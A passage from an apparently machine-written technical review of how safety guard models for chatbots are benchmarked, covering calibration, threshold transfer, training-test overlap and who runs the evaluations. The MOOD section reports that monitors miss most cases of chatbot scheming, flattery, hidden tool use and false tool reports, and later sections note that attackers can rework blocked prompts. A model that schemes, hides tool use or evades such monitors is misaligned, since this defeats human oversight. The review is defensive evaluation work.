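| Llama Guard 3, XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, XSTest | 5.0% | 3.3% |

The guards were the same, so the difference must come from the procedure, such as the binning, the input format or how each team computed the probability.

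### Recalibrating a finished guard

An operator can adjust a guard's confidence without retraining it. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of doing so, all simple changes to z.

Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T:

z′ = z / T

Temperature scaling divides a guard model's logit z by a positive constant T before converting it to a probability. With z = 1.5, p(unsafe) is 0.82 at T = 1 and 0.68 at T = 2. The operator picks the T that minimises negative log-likelihood on labelled examples. Dividing by T never changes the sign of z, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks had become less well calibrated even as their error rates fell, and recommends temperature scaling as simple and often the most effective remedy.

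Contextual calibration subtracts the log-odds that the guard gives to an input without content, such as a single space:

z′ = z − z_blank

Contextual calibration needs no examples, only the guard's input format. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced the method to improve the accuracy of general-purpose models. It raised one 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%.

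Batch calibration, from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs without labels. If b is the average p(unsafe) over the batch, then

z′ = z − log(b / (1 − b))

Both subtractions have the same effect as moving the threshold. After contextual calibration, a guard flags every prompt whose original p(unsafe) is above the value for a blank input. After batch calibration, it flags every prompt that scores above the batch average.

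| Method | Data needed | Original p(unsafe) at which the verdict changes | Guards with lower mean ECE, prompts | Guards with lower mean ECE, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled examples | 0.5 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 9 |
| Contextual calibration | A blank input | Score of the blank input | 5 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Batch calibration | Unlabelled inputs from the target source | Average score in the batch | 0 of 6 | 5 of 9 |

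Contextual calibration lowered the mean ECE on prompts slightly for five guards, by 0.2 to 2.9 points, and raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a p(unsafe) of 0.5%, so the method moved its threshold from 0.5 to 0.005. WildGuard's ECE then fell to almost zero on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, and rose from 19.8% to 39.0% on ToxicChat, where few are. The strict Aegis guard gives a blank prompt a p(unsafe) of 71%, so its threshold went up. Its ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.5% on ToxicChat and rose from 50.5% to 58.7% on HarmBench. Whether contextual calibration helps depends largely on whether the threshold shift suits the test's share of harmful items, which can't be inferred from a blank prompt.

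Batch calibration treats a high average score as bias even when most of the batch is harmful. With it, WildGuard's expected calibration error on HarmBench rose from 6.3% to 30.6%. On live traffic, where nearly every prompt is harmless, it would flag any prompt that scored slightly above average.

Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets, but their average for prompts includes XSTest. For the original Llama Guard, temperature scaling lowered that average from 28.5% to 26.3%. Without XSTest, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%.

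Temperatures fitted on data from the target collection did much better. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for WildGuardTest on 100 items from WildGuardMix's training split.

| Guard | Prompt ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

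A recalibrated guard therefore has the same weakness as the guard's own scores, because it looks best on data like the data used to adjust it. Hu reports larger gains, with ECE falling by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but only for general-purpose models and with recalibration fitted on half of the pooled benchmark items and tested on the other half. The verdicts didn't change, and Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless items after its ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118.

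An operator who wants to send doubtful cases to a human needs a model that is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. Temperature scaling can't change how verdicts rank by confidence. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the items, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B but only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking.

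### Bad ranking and shifted probabilities

A guard can fail on unfamiliar data because it no longer ranks harmful items above harmless ones, or because all its scores have shifted while the ranking is intact. A new threshold can fix only the shift. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) finds both failures in safety classifiers for images with text. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which covers detectors of attacks on chatbots, proposes measuring the two separately, with AUROC for the ranking and recall at a fixed threshold for the shift.

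Górski and colleagues document shifted probabilities in detail for an early version of Baszta. At a threshold of 0.5, its macro-F1 was 0.900 on validation data from its own collection and 0.178 on Gadzi Język. The table shows how well it ranked the Gadzi Język prompts and the average probability it gave to prompts that belong to each category.

| Category | Prompts in the category, of 520 | AUROC | Mean probability, Gadzi Język | Mean probability, validation |
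|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Sex | 18 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Hate | 43 | 0.86 | 0.55 | – |
| Crime | 505 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Vulgar | 4 | 0.49 | 0.13 | – |

For self-harm and sexual content, the guard ranked the right prompts near the top but missed most of them because it gave them a probability below 0.5. Górski and colleagues then tried two standard corrections, both fitted on validation data. Platt scaling, which replaces z with az + b, raised the macro-F1 to 0.218, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, raised it to 0.216. Neither could do much because the validation data did not reflect the shift. Harmful texts there already had high scores, which left little to correct.

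The guard's macro-F1 was 0.603 with a separate threshold for each category, chosen on Gadzi Język itself. Górski and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem was calibration and that the guard could still discriminate. The evidence is good for sex and self-harm but weak for crime, where a classifier that flagged all 520 prompts would get the same F1 of 0.985. Crime contributes 0.197 of the 0.603. The AUROC for crime also rests on only 15 prompts without that label, and four vulgar prompts are too few to judge ranking.

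Larger guards can also rank examples well but classify them poorly at a given threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma has an AUPRC of 0.909 on replies from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset but an F1 of only 0.262 at a threshold of 0.5. Presumably about half of those replies are harmful, so flagging every reply would give an F1 of about 0.67. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B has a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (0.898 against 0.845) but a lower F1 (0.689 against 0.776).

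*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, reports that F1 for ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 peaks at a threshold near 0.1. Testing these guards only at 0.5 understates the F1 they could reach. But a peak found on the test data is an upper limit, and an operator would need labelled examples from the same source to get near it.

### Thresholds set on one dataset and used on another

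Operators often decide what share of false alarms they can accept, say 5%, and choose the threshold that flags that share of a set of harmless prompts. *Beyond AUROC* measures how well such a threshold transfers by comparing the target with the false-positive rate at the same threshold on a second set of harmless prompts. If the guard's scores are higher overall on the second source, the rate there can be far above the target even though the guard still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones within that source.

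The clearest measurements come from classifiers of unsafe images, which are not guard models in the sense used here but have the same kind of threshold. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds were set for a 5% false-positive rate on one benchmark's training data. On that benchmark's test split, the rate was 5.1% with a single selected instruction prompt and 6.0% with scores averaged over several prompts. On another benchmark, the same thresholds gave rates of 19.5% and 17.4%. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, the worst result came from a threshold set for a 5% rate, which flagged 79.5% of the harmless items in other data. Moving the threshold fixed some of these cases, but the researchers chose the new threshold on the same items they then used to measure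 the false-positive rate. The improvement therefore shows that the scores had shifted, but it doesn't predict the rate on new data.

*Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector, applies one threshold to every dataset, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. It also calculates the threshold each dataset would need to reach 1%, and reports the standard deviation of the differences between these thresholds and the common one. A small spread means that one threshold suits all the sources. However, every source contributed to the choice of the common threshold, so the spread describes only familiar sources and could be larger for a new one.

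Setting a threshold for a new source takes a fair number of harmless prompts from it. If the true false positive rate is 1%, the rate measured on 1,000 such prompts has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so it could easily be as low as 0.4% or as high as 1.6%.

### Thresholds as a source of inflated scores

Górski and colleagues report that their choice of thresholds inflated their own results. For the final version of Baszta, they split Gadzi Język into 172 prompts for fitting and 348 for testing, so that no test prompt influenced the thresholds. Macro-F1 on the test prompts was 0.493 at the default threshold, 0.603 with fitted thresholds, and 0.699 with a fitted temperature and threshold for each category. Sójka's published score was 0.619, so Baszta appeared to lead.

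Gadzi Język contains no safe text, and almost every prompt in it is labelled crime, so flagging everything as crime carries almost no penalty. Fitting on it gave a crime threshold of 0.025 and a temperature of 4.3. The crime logit for a typical safe text was about −3.3. Dividing by 4.3 gives −0.77, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.3, more than ten times the threshold. With these settings, Baszta flagged every safe text.

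Górski and colleagues then refitted the same model's settings on the mixed set that supplied the thresholds for the outside benchmarks. The set has 4,522 texts, 1,741 of them safe.

| | Settings fitted on Gadzi Język | Settings fitted on the mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Safe texts flagged | 100% | 5.5% |
| Macro-F1, mixed set | 0.742 | 0.952 |
| Macro-F1, Gadzi Język | 0.700 | 0.496 |

No setting they tried did well on both. The 0.952 is also an in-distribution score, and 4.7% of the distinct texts in the mixed set appear in Baszta's training data. Properly separating the fitting prompts from the test prompts had removed one kind of leakage, but the larger problem remained that both halves lacked the safe text that makes up most of a deployed guard's input.

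Temperature scaling also had a mixed effect on Baszta's probabilities on Gadzi Język. It improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and label, from 0.075 to 0.068, but raised the ECE from 0.092 to 0.107. Both ECEs are lower than Sójka's 0.136. These ECEs are averages over five categories, four of which apply to fewer than one prompt in ten, so a guard can get a low ECE on those four by giving almost every prompt a probability near zero.

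Baszta led Sójka because Górski and colleagues had tuned Baszta's threshold and left Sójka's at 0.5. When they fitted thresholds for both guards on the same 187 prompts and tested on the other 333, Sójka moved ahead, with a macro-F1 of 0.782 against the 0.712 reported earlier. The 95% interval for the difference between the guards runs from −0.263 to +0.046, so neither has a proven lead. This comparison is fair, but both guards' settings were still chosen without any safe text.

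The four outside Polish benchmarks do contain harmless items, and Sójka's F1 on each also depends heavily on its thresholds. The scores reported earlier use thresholds fitted on the mixed set. Comparing them with the scores at default thresholds shows how much Sójka gained from fitting.

| Benchmark | Baszta, fitted | Sójka, default | Sójka, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLEJ CBD | 0.671 | 0.088 | 0.438 |
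| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 0.562 | 0.290 | 0.475 |
| HateCheck-PL | 0.644 | 0.527 | 0.767 |
| BAN-PL | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.754 |

Baszta leads Sójka on two of the four benchmarks when Sójka's thresholds are fitted, and would lead on three if Sójka used its default settings. Górski and colleagues point out that the mixed set somewhat favours Sójka because it includes texts from Sójka's training corpus.

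The wider comparison has the same imbalance, since it tested a tuned Baszta against HerBERT-PL-Guard and the smallest Qwen guard at their default settings. HerBERT-PL-Guard still beat Baszta on three of the four benchmarks, and tuning would be expected only to improve its scores. For the Qwen guard, choosing whether to count the "controversial" label as unsafe works like setting a threshold. Counting it as unsafe raised the guard's F1 on BAN-PL from 0.263 to 0.623, but also raised its false-positive rate from 7.8% to 46.8%.

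## Building a test the guards have not trained on

Górski and colleagues built Baszta, chose the benchmarks and decided how to run the rival guards. Most published comparisons of guards are made in a similar way. To judge one, a reader needs to know who built the test data, who ran the guards, and whether the guards could have trained on the items. Existing tests differ on all three points, and each test is weak on at least one.

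### Pools of public datasets

Bassani and Sanchez (2024), two researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre who had no guard of their own in the comparison, built an early large pool of test data called *GuardBench*. They reviewed more than 100 safety datasets and kept 35. They rejected datasets labeled by an automated tool and left out attacks that try to get past a chatbot's safety training. They then added five datasets of their own. Four are machine translations of about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish, and the fifth contains 22,180 replies to unsafe questions, half of them safe.

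Bassani and Sanchez ran 13 models on all 40 datasets and put an asterisk on a score if the model had trained on that dataset's training split. Some of the asterisks belong to an early version of MD-Judge, whose developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on BeaverTails, ToxicChat and a large collection of chat logs. Bassani and Sanchez also tested the ordinary instruction-following version of Mistral 7B, using MD-Judge's list of forbidden content as its instructions. Comparing the two models shows roughly what MD-Judge gained from safety training.

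| Test (F1) | MD-Judge | Mistral with MD-Judge's policy | MD-Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (in MD-Judge's training) | 0.887 | 0.740 | +0.147 |
| ToxicChat (in MD-Judge's training) | 0.816 | 0.671 | +0.145 |
| Replies to unsafe questions | 0.842 | 0.769 | +0.073 |
| All English prompts, merged | 0.861 | 0.856 | +0.005 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.774 | 0.779 | −0.005 |
| XSTest | 0.858 | 0.878 | −0.020 |

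MD-Judge leads by almost 0.15 on its two training collections and by almost nothing on the merged English prompts, which presumably include ToxicChat. A buyer who saw only the BeaverTails and ToxicChat rows would greatly overestimate what the training achieved on prompts. A smaller model that its developers fine-tuned only on ToxicChat is a more extreme case. It has the best ToxicChat score of all 13 models, 0.822, but scores 0.583 on the merged prompts. The pattern has exceptions, such as HarmfulQA, a set of multi-turn conversations with no asterisk, on which MD-Judge leads by 0.249.

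The asterisks depend on the evaluators knowing what each model trained on and remembering to mark it. Two of the 13 models are hate-speech classifiers fine-tuned on ToxiGen, one of the 40 datasets, but neither has an asterisk there.

In October 2025, GuardBench's public leaderboard listed 15 guards, with IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B first at an average F1 of 86.4 out of 100. Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4 were missing, and the sections on detailed results and reproducibility were still marked "coming soon". The leaderboard covers guards from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't help anyone choose among current ones.

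The leaderboard's average also weights the data oddly, because five of its six columns hold essentially the same prompts in five languages. MD-Judge comes eleventh because it scores between 66 and 72 on the four translations. On English prompts and English replies alone, it would come fifth. The column for replies has about 33,000 items, which matches the combined size of the BeaverTails test set and the replies that Bassani and Sanchez generated. If those are its contents, about a third of the column comes from a collection MD-Judge trained on, and the leaderboard does not mark the overlap.

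IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places, and quotes a developer on how well they did on "benchmarks we hadn't tested them on". The GuardBench paper came out before IBM's guards, but the 35 older datasets were already public when IBM built the guards. IBM also says it had run the guards on various public datasets, which the article doesn't list. Even if IBM hadn't tested a guard on a dataset, it could still have trained the guard on it.

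In 2026, Harsh and colleagues built a newer pool of 79,331 texts and ran 14 guards on it. RealToxicityPrompts supplies 85% of the texts, including all the safe ones. Bassani and Sanchez had explicitly excluded that dataset because its labels come from Google's Perspective service. Because it also supplies 73% of the harmful texts, the overall recall that Harsh and colleagues use to rank the guards mostly measures agreement with Perspective.

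| Guard | Recall, RealToxicityPrompts | Recall, BeaverTails | Recall, HarmBench | Overall recall | Rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge | 62.2% | 94.2% | 99.0% | 70.9% | 4 |
| EthicalEye | 71.5% | 30.8% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 8 |
| GuardReasoner 3B | 39.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% | 51.1% | 10 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.0% | 63.1% | 92.2% | 33.3% | 12 |

EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, ranks above GuardReasoner although it misses 93% of the HarmBench requests. Harsh and colleagues say that rankings hold across the sources, which is roughly true of the best guards but not of this pair.

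Of the sources in this pool, BeaverTails carries the clearest risk that guards had trained on it. Harsh and colleagues used a later MD-Judge, built on a different base model. It ranked second in recall on BeaverTails but sixth on RealToxicityPrompts, and if its developers kept BeaverTails in the training data, the higher ranking is partly an in-distribution result. Other guards may also have trained on some of the items, because Harsh and colleagues started from 27,186 BeaverTails items without naming the split, whereas GuardBench's BeaverTails test set has 11,088. BeaverTails also draws prompts from Anthropic's published harmlessness data, which *TRACE* lists as training data for ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard.

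The pool also has a labelling problem. Harsh and colleagues say their evaluation covers prompts and not responses, but the BeaverTails annotators judged each question and answer together, and the Perspective score for each RealToxicityPrompts item averages the scores of the prompt and its continuation. A guard that saw only the prompt could lose points for missing harm in text it never received.

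### One harness for 35 guards

Pooling datasets does not remove differences in how people run the guards. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 guards on 44 datasets through one harness, the software that sends each test item to a guard and turns the output into a verdict. A separate adapter for each guard kept its published prompt format, settings and way of stating a verdict. A developer whose own guard came third ran the comparison, but at least every guard was tested on the same items with the same software.

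Oblakov and colleagues ran their own guard's weights on the same rows through both this harness and an older internal one. The counts below follow from their published rates.

| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Altered Russian prompts: false alarms among 3,599 safe | 475 | 500 |
| Altered Russian prompts: misses among 2,756 harmful | 354 | 339 |
| Altered Russian prompts: F1 | 0.853 | 0.852 |
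| Russian replies: false alarms among 884 safe | 23 | 38 |
| Russian replies: misses among 61 harmful | 10 | 11 |
| Russian replies: F1 | 0.756 | 0.671 |

On prompts, the two harnesses' F1 scores agree almost exactly, though at least 40 verdicts differ. On replies, 16 extra errors in 945 items lowered F1 by 0.085, because so few of the replies are harmful that 15 more false alarms cut precision from 0.689 to 0.568. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks fourth of 15 guards on those replies in the comparison harness. With the internal harness's score, it would rank ninth at best if the other guards' scores did not change, even though the model and data are the same. A difference of a few hundredths between two guards that two teams ran separately is therefore very weak evidence that one is better, particularly on a test with few harmful items.

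A shared harness can also unintentionally put some guards at a disadvantage. Oblakov and colleagues gave every guard the replies without the original prompts, formatted as if a user had written them. This format was unfamiliar to guards trained to read a reply together with its prompt. The team tried the natural format only for its own guard on one dataset, where it lowered macro-F1 slightly, from 0.807 to 0.799. The effect on the other 34 guards is unknown.

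Missing verdicts are another problem. Running 35 guards on 44 datasets gives 1,540 scores. One score is missing entirely, and 81 others leave out items on which the guard gave no usable answer, up to 421 of 1,709. Oblakov and colleagues grade each guard only on the items it answered. Counting unanswered items as errors could never raise a score, so guards that often fail to answer get a small unearned advantage.

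### A set that stays closed until the guard is final

A reserved set can reveal the inflation that comes from choosing between versions of a guard by their test scores. Oblakov and colleagues didn't record how often they had consulted their three development sets, but they kept back the 156 Russian dialogues described earlier until the guard was final. They then scored the dialogues and rescored the development sets in the same run. The development scores matched the earlier figures to ten decimal places, so the harness can't explain any difference between them and the score on the reserved dialogues.

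The false-positive rate on replies was 56.3%, against 4.3% and 19.3% on two of the development sets. The guard flagged 22 of the 40 safe refusals and 18 of the 31 safe replies that went along with the user. Most published guard scores come from development sets, with no reserved set to check them against.

Selection on the development sets is only one possible reason for the jump. All 156 dialogues open with an attempt to manipulate the chatbot, and the guard received each reply without that opening, so the safe replies are an odd and difficult sample. Oblakov and colleagues call the set a stress test for this reason. They also published no other guard's score on it, so a reader can't tell whether 56.3% is unusually bad. The set can't measure false alarms on prompts, since every prompt is an attack.

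Even this set may share items with the training data. The team ran its usual removal procedure against the set but left it out of the later, more thorough scan. The same procedure had left a 21.3% overlap with the Aegis 2.0 test prompts. The set can also serve as a held-out test only once. The team has now seen the result, so any attempt to fix the false alarms on role-play replies makes the 156 dialogues a development set for the next version.

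### Failures kept out of the training data on purpose

It is hard to find a kind of harm that a released guard has certainly not been trained on, because developers use huge training mixtures and seldom publish them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards. Their benchmark, MOOD, has a fixed training set of 85,164 labelled conversations, built on prompts from Anthropic's public data, and seven test sets, each with a type of bad behaviour that the training set leaves out. The team used a language model to look for the seven behaviours in samples of the training data. It flagged under 1% of most samples, and most of those flags were mistakes.

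Every guard gets the same budget of false alarms. If S(x) is the guard's score for conversation x, the evaluator picks the threshold t for which

P(S(x) > t) = 0.01

over 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as the training data. About 22 of them then count as unsafe, and the result is the share of each harmful test set that scores above t. This removes prevalence from the comparison, and no one can tune a threshold on the unfamiliar data.

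The table gives the results for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, alone and together with two detectors of unfamiliar text. One measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model trained on the safe training conversations predicts a conversation. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's internal activations for a conversation and those for safe training conversations, which allows for how much the latter vary. The combined score is S_guard + λ × S_unfamiliar, with λ as large as possible without lowering recall on familiar harmful conversations.

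| Test set | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations like those in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Chatbot tries to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False claims about tools that are missing or failed | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
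| Mean of the seven unfamiliar sets | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The averages in the last row are recalculated. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues report 38.8% and 45.7%, but those figures can be reproduced only by counting the familiar set in the first row as an eighth test, which adds an in-distribution score to the average of a benchmark designed to exclude such scores. Without that set, the fall is steeper, from 90.8% to 31.3%, and the detectors help slightly more than the paper reports.

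Part of that fall has little to do with ordinary guard use. The training labels cover harmful content, but they don't include rules against a chatbot writing insecure code or lying about a failed tool. A guard that catches none of the insecure code was never trained to flag it. The jailbreak row is closest to what companies use guards for, and recall there is about half the in-distribution figure at the same threshold.

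The detectors can flag harmless text because it is unfamiliar. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data lowered its rate to 7.6% with no loss of average recall, but a developer would have to know in advance to include Swahili. The guard alone may have flagged nothing because it cannot recognize harm in Swahili, and the test could not check this because it included no harmful Swahili conversations.

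The public MOOD Bench leaderboard had nine entries in May 2026, all from the Gemma 2 9B experiments. The guard with the Mahalanobis distance ranked first at 0.467. The overall column has the same flaw as the paper's average because it includes the familiar set, although its description mentions only unfamiliar sets. Without the familiar set, the top guard scored 0.403. The Swahili column was empty, so visitors couldn't see that this method flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation in the paper.

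MOOD can show that a way of training guards generalises badly, but it can't rank the guards people download, because its rules allow only guards trained on its data. The test is also independent only of the fine-tuning data, because the base models had already been trained on much of the internet.

Another way to get unfamiliar items is to start from written rules. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the multilingual PolyGuard, groups test items by the regulations or policies of a domain. For the European Union's AI Act, it scores guards on 27 separate rules. The first Llama Guard averages an F1 of 0.130 and Llama Guard 2 averages 0.478, with results from 0.053 on one rule to 0.821 on another. The smallest Llama Guard 3 has the best average of the three, 0.504, but its F1 stays between 0.466 and 0.545 on every rule. A coin toss would give similar scores if half the items break the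 rule. None of these guards had the AI Act as its policy, so the scores reflect coverage more than errors.

### Tests run by companies

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* "in partnership with NVIDIA", and several of the guards it compares are NVIDIA's. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The comparison uses 7,232 prompts, about 70% of them from ToxicChat and the rest from WildGuardTest and XSTest. The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three datasets. A guard that flagged every prompt would average about 0.45.

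Artificial Analysis discloses its methods better than most. It prints every prompt it used, explains which guards ran in their native format and which needed a policy that it wrote itself, and charts recall separately from the share of safe prompts each guard allows. Readers can therefore see that ShieldGemma's score partly reflects the single broad guideline Artificial Analysis gave it, which covers more than the four categories Google built the guard for.

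All three datasets, however, have been public since 2023 or 2024, and WildGuardTest comes from the same project as the WildGuard model. Even without any influence from NVIDIA on the results, the choice of tests can favour developers that trained on related data. Artificial Analysis describes the article as less than a full benchmark launch.

White Circle, which sells guard models, made *CircleGuardBench* and released the leaderboard together with two of its own guards. It says these guards beat ShieldGemma, PromptGuard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics. The company chose the 17 harm categories, collected the items and wrote the scoring formula for a benchmark that scores its own products. Some of the questions come from public chat logs and HarmBench, which other developers could have trained on.

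Two of the benchmark's design choices affect the scores. Three language models judged the responses, and White Circle removed every response on which they disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner but also removes the borderline cases, where guards differ most. The final score multiplies the guard's F1 scores together and then applies a penalty for slowness, which caps a perfect but slow guard at 0.7. A fast guard with an F1 of 0.85 on two tests (0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72) therefore outranks a slow one that makes no mistakes. An operator with a tight time limit might accept that tradeoff, but it reflects a judgment about what matters by a company with its own product to promote.

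### What no design gets around

| Test | Who built the data | Who ran the guards | Could the guards have trained on the items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | Other researchers; five sets by Bassani and Sanchez | Bassani and Sanchez | Yes, all but the five new sets were already public |
| The 14-guard comparison | Other researchers | Harsh and colleagues | Yes, especially BeaverTails |
| The 35-guard harness | Other researchers; three groups by HiveTraceLab | HiveTraceLab | Yes, including HiveTraceLab's own guard |
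| The 156 reserved dialogues | HiveTraceLab | HiveTraceLab, on its own guard only | Unlikely, but the final scan left the set out |
| MOOD | Feng, Srivastava and colleagues | The same team, on guards it trained | No, apart from the base models' pretraining |
| Artificial Analysis | Other researchers | Artificial Analysis, with NVIDIA as partner | Yes |
| CircleGuardBench | White Circle | White Circle | Yes, in part |

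Public tests end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which concerns general language models, reports that some public base models can write out complete test questions and answers that were not in their input. If the same happens with safety benchmarks, a guard could inherit test items from its base model, and an audit of the guard's own training data would not reveal them.

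The same paper proposes a stricter correction than deleting the copied items. It marks every leaked item wrong and keeps the size of the test the same. For recall or accuracy, with a share c of the items leaked, the score becomes

A_strict = (1 − c) × A_clean

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's recall on the S-Eval attacks was 0.806, and it fell to 0.784 after the overlapping tenth was deleted. Its strict score, which counts the overlapping items as wrong, is about 0.71. Baszta's strict accuracy on PL-Guard would be at most 1 in 900. The strict score makes sense as a lower bound, because it understates the performance of a guard that would have got the copied items right anyway.

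Keeping a test private avoids leaks, but then nobody outside can check its labels or see whether the items favour the developer's own guard. HiveTraceLab's corpus, test sets and evaluation code are internal. Open guards allow a partial solution, because anyone can download the weights. A neutral evaluator could write new prompts, run every guard offline, publish the results with the items, and write new prompts for the next round. I haven't seen these teams do all of this. Young did something like the first half with his 145 new prompts, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* points to proposals for benchmarks that update continuously. His results also show how much the quality of such a set depends on including both harmful and safe prompts and on using labels that fit the guards' policies.

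Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs no secret items, but it requires retraining the guard for every dataset. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tried a version of it on MOOD, using a 9-billion-parameter model. They trained seven guards on one extra test set each and seven on all but one. The more varied training data helped noticeably on scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference on most of the other sets. A research group with a fixed dataset can manage fourteen training runs for one experiment, but a company is unlikely to do that for every release.

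A fixed list of prompts also doesn't measure how well a guard handles someone who changes a prompt after seeing it blocked. Anyone can do this at home with an open guard, as often as they like. GuardBench leaves out such attacks, Oblakov and colleagues say they didn't test attackers who adapt to their released weights, and CircleGuardBench uses a fixed set of attacks that White Circle collected. Recall on any of these sets is best read as an upper limit on recall against a determined attacker.

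### What a guard's report should contain

Most of the failures that inflate a guard's scores would be visible if its developer published the following.

- The sources of the training data, and a mark on every test set that shares one. Without it, a reader can't tell that WildGuard's lead over Nemotron Safety Guard V2 on WildGuardTest comes from a home test.
- The overlap between the training texts and each test, the search method, and the score both with the copies deleted and with the copies marked wrong. This exposes memorised test items. An overlap of zero from exact matching alone is weak evidence.
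- The score on at least one dataset that the developer left out of training completely, ideally from a leave-one-dataset-out run. This exposes cues that identify a dataset instead of harm.
- The score of the untrained base model with the same policy in its instructions. Without it, a reader can't see that MD-Judge barely beats an ordinary Mistral model on the merged English prompts.
- The policy behind the training labels, and results under a second set of rules. A lead that doubles or disappears when the rules change, as the Aegis guard's did on XSafety, is partly a disagreement about what counts as harmful.
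- The number of harmful and safe items in each test, with recall and the false-positive rate next to F1. In the 35-guard run, the three highest F1 scores on XSafety belong to guards that flagged at least 97.5% of the safe prompts.
- False-positive rates on several kinds of harmless text, including a random sample of ordinary traffic. This exposes over-blocking that attack-only benchmarks reward.
- The threshold, the data behind it, and the thresholds of the rival guards, plus expected calibration error on data from another source. This exposes tuning on the test set, and comparisons in which only the developer's guard got tuned.
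- The exact input format, the software that served the model, and the number of items without a usable verdict, counted as errors. This exposes differences that come from the harness.
- One run on a reserved set after the guard is final, with a confidence interval, and a count of how often the team consulted its other tests. This exposes scores that rose because the team kept choosing whatever scored best.
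- Who paid for the evaluation, who chose the tests, and which of the guards belong to either. This exposes a comparison that someone arranged around a product.
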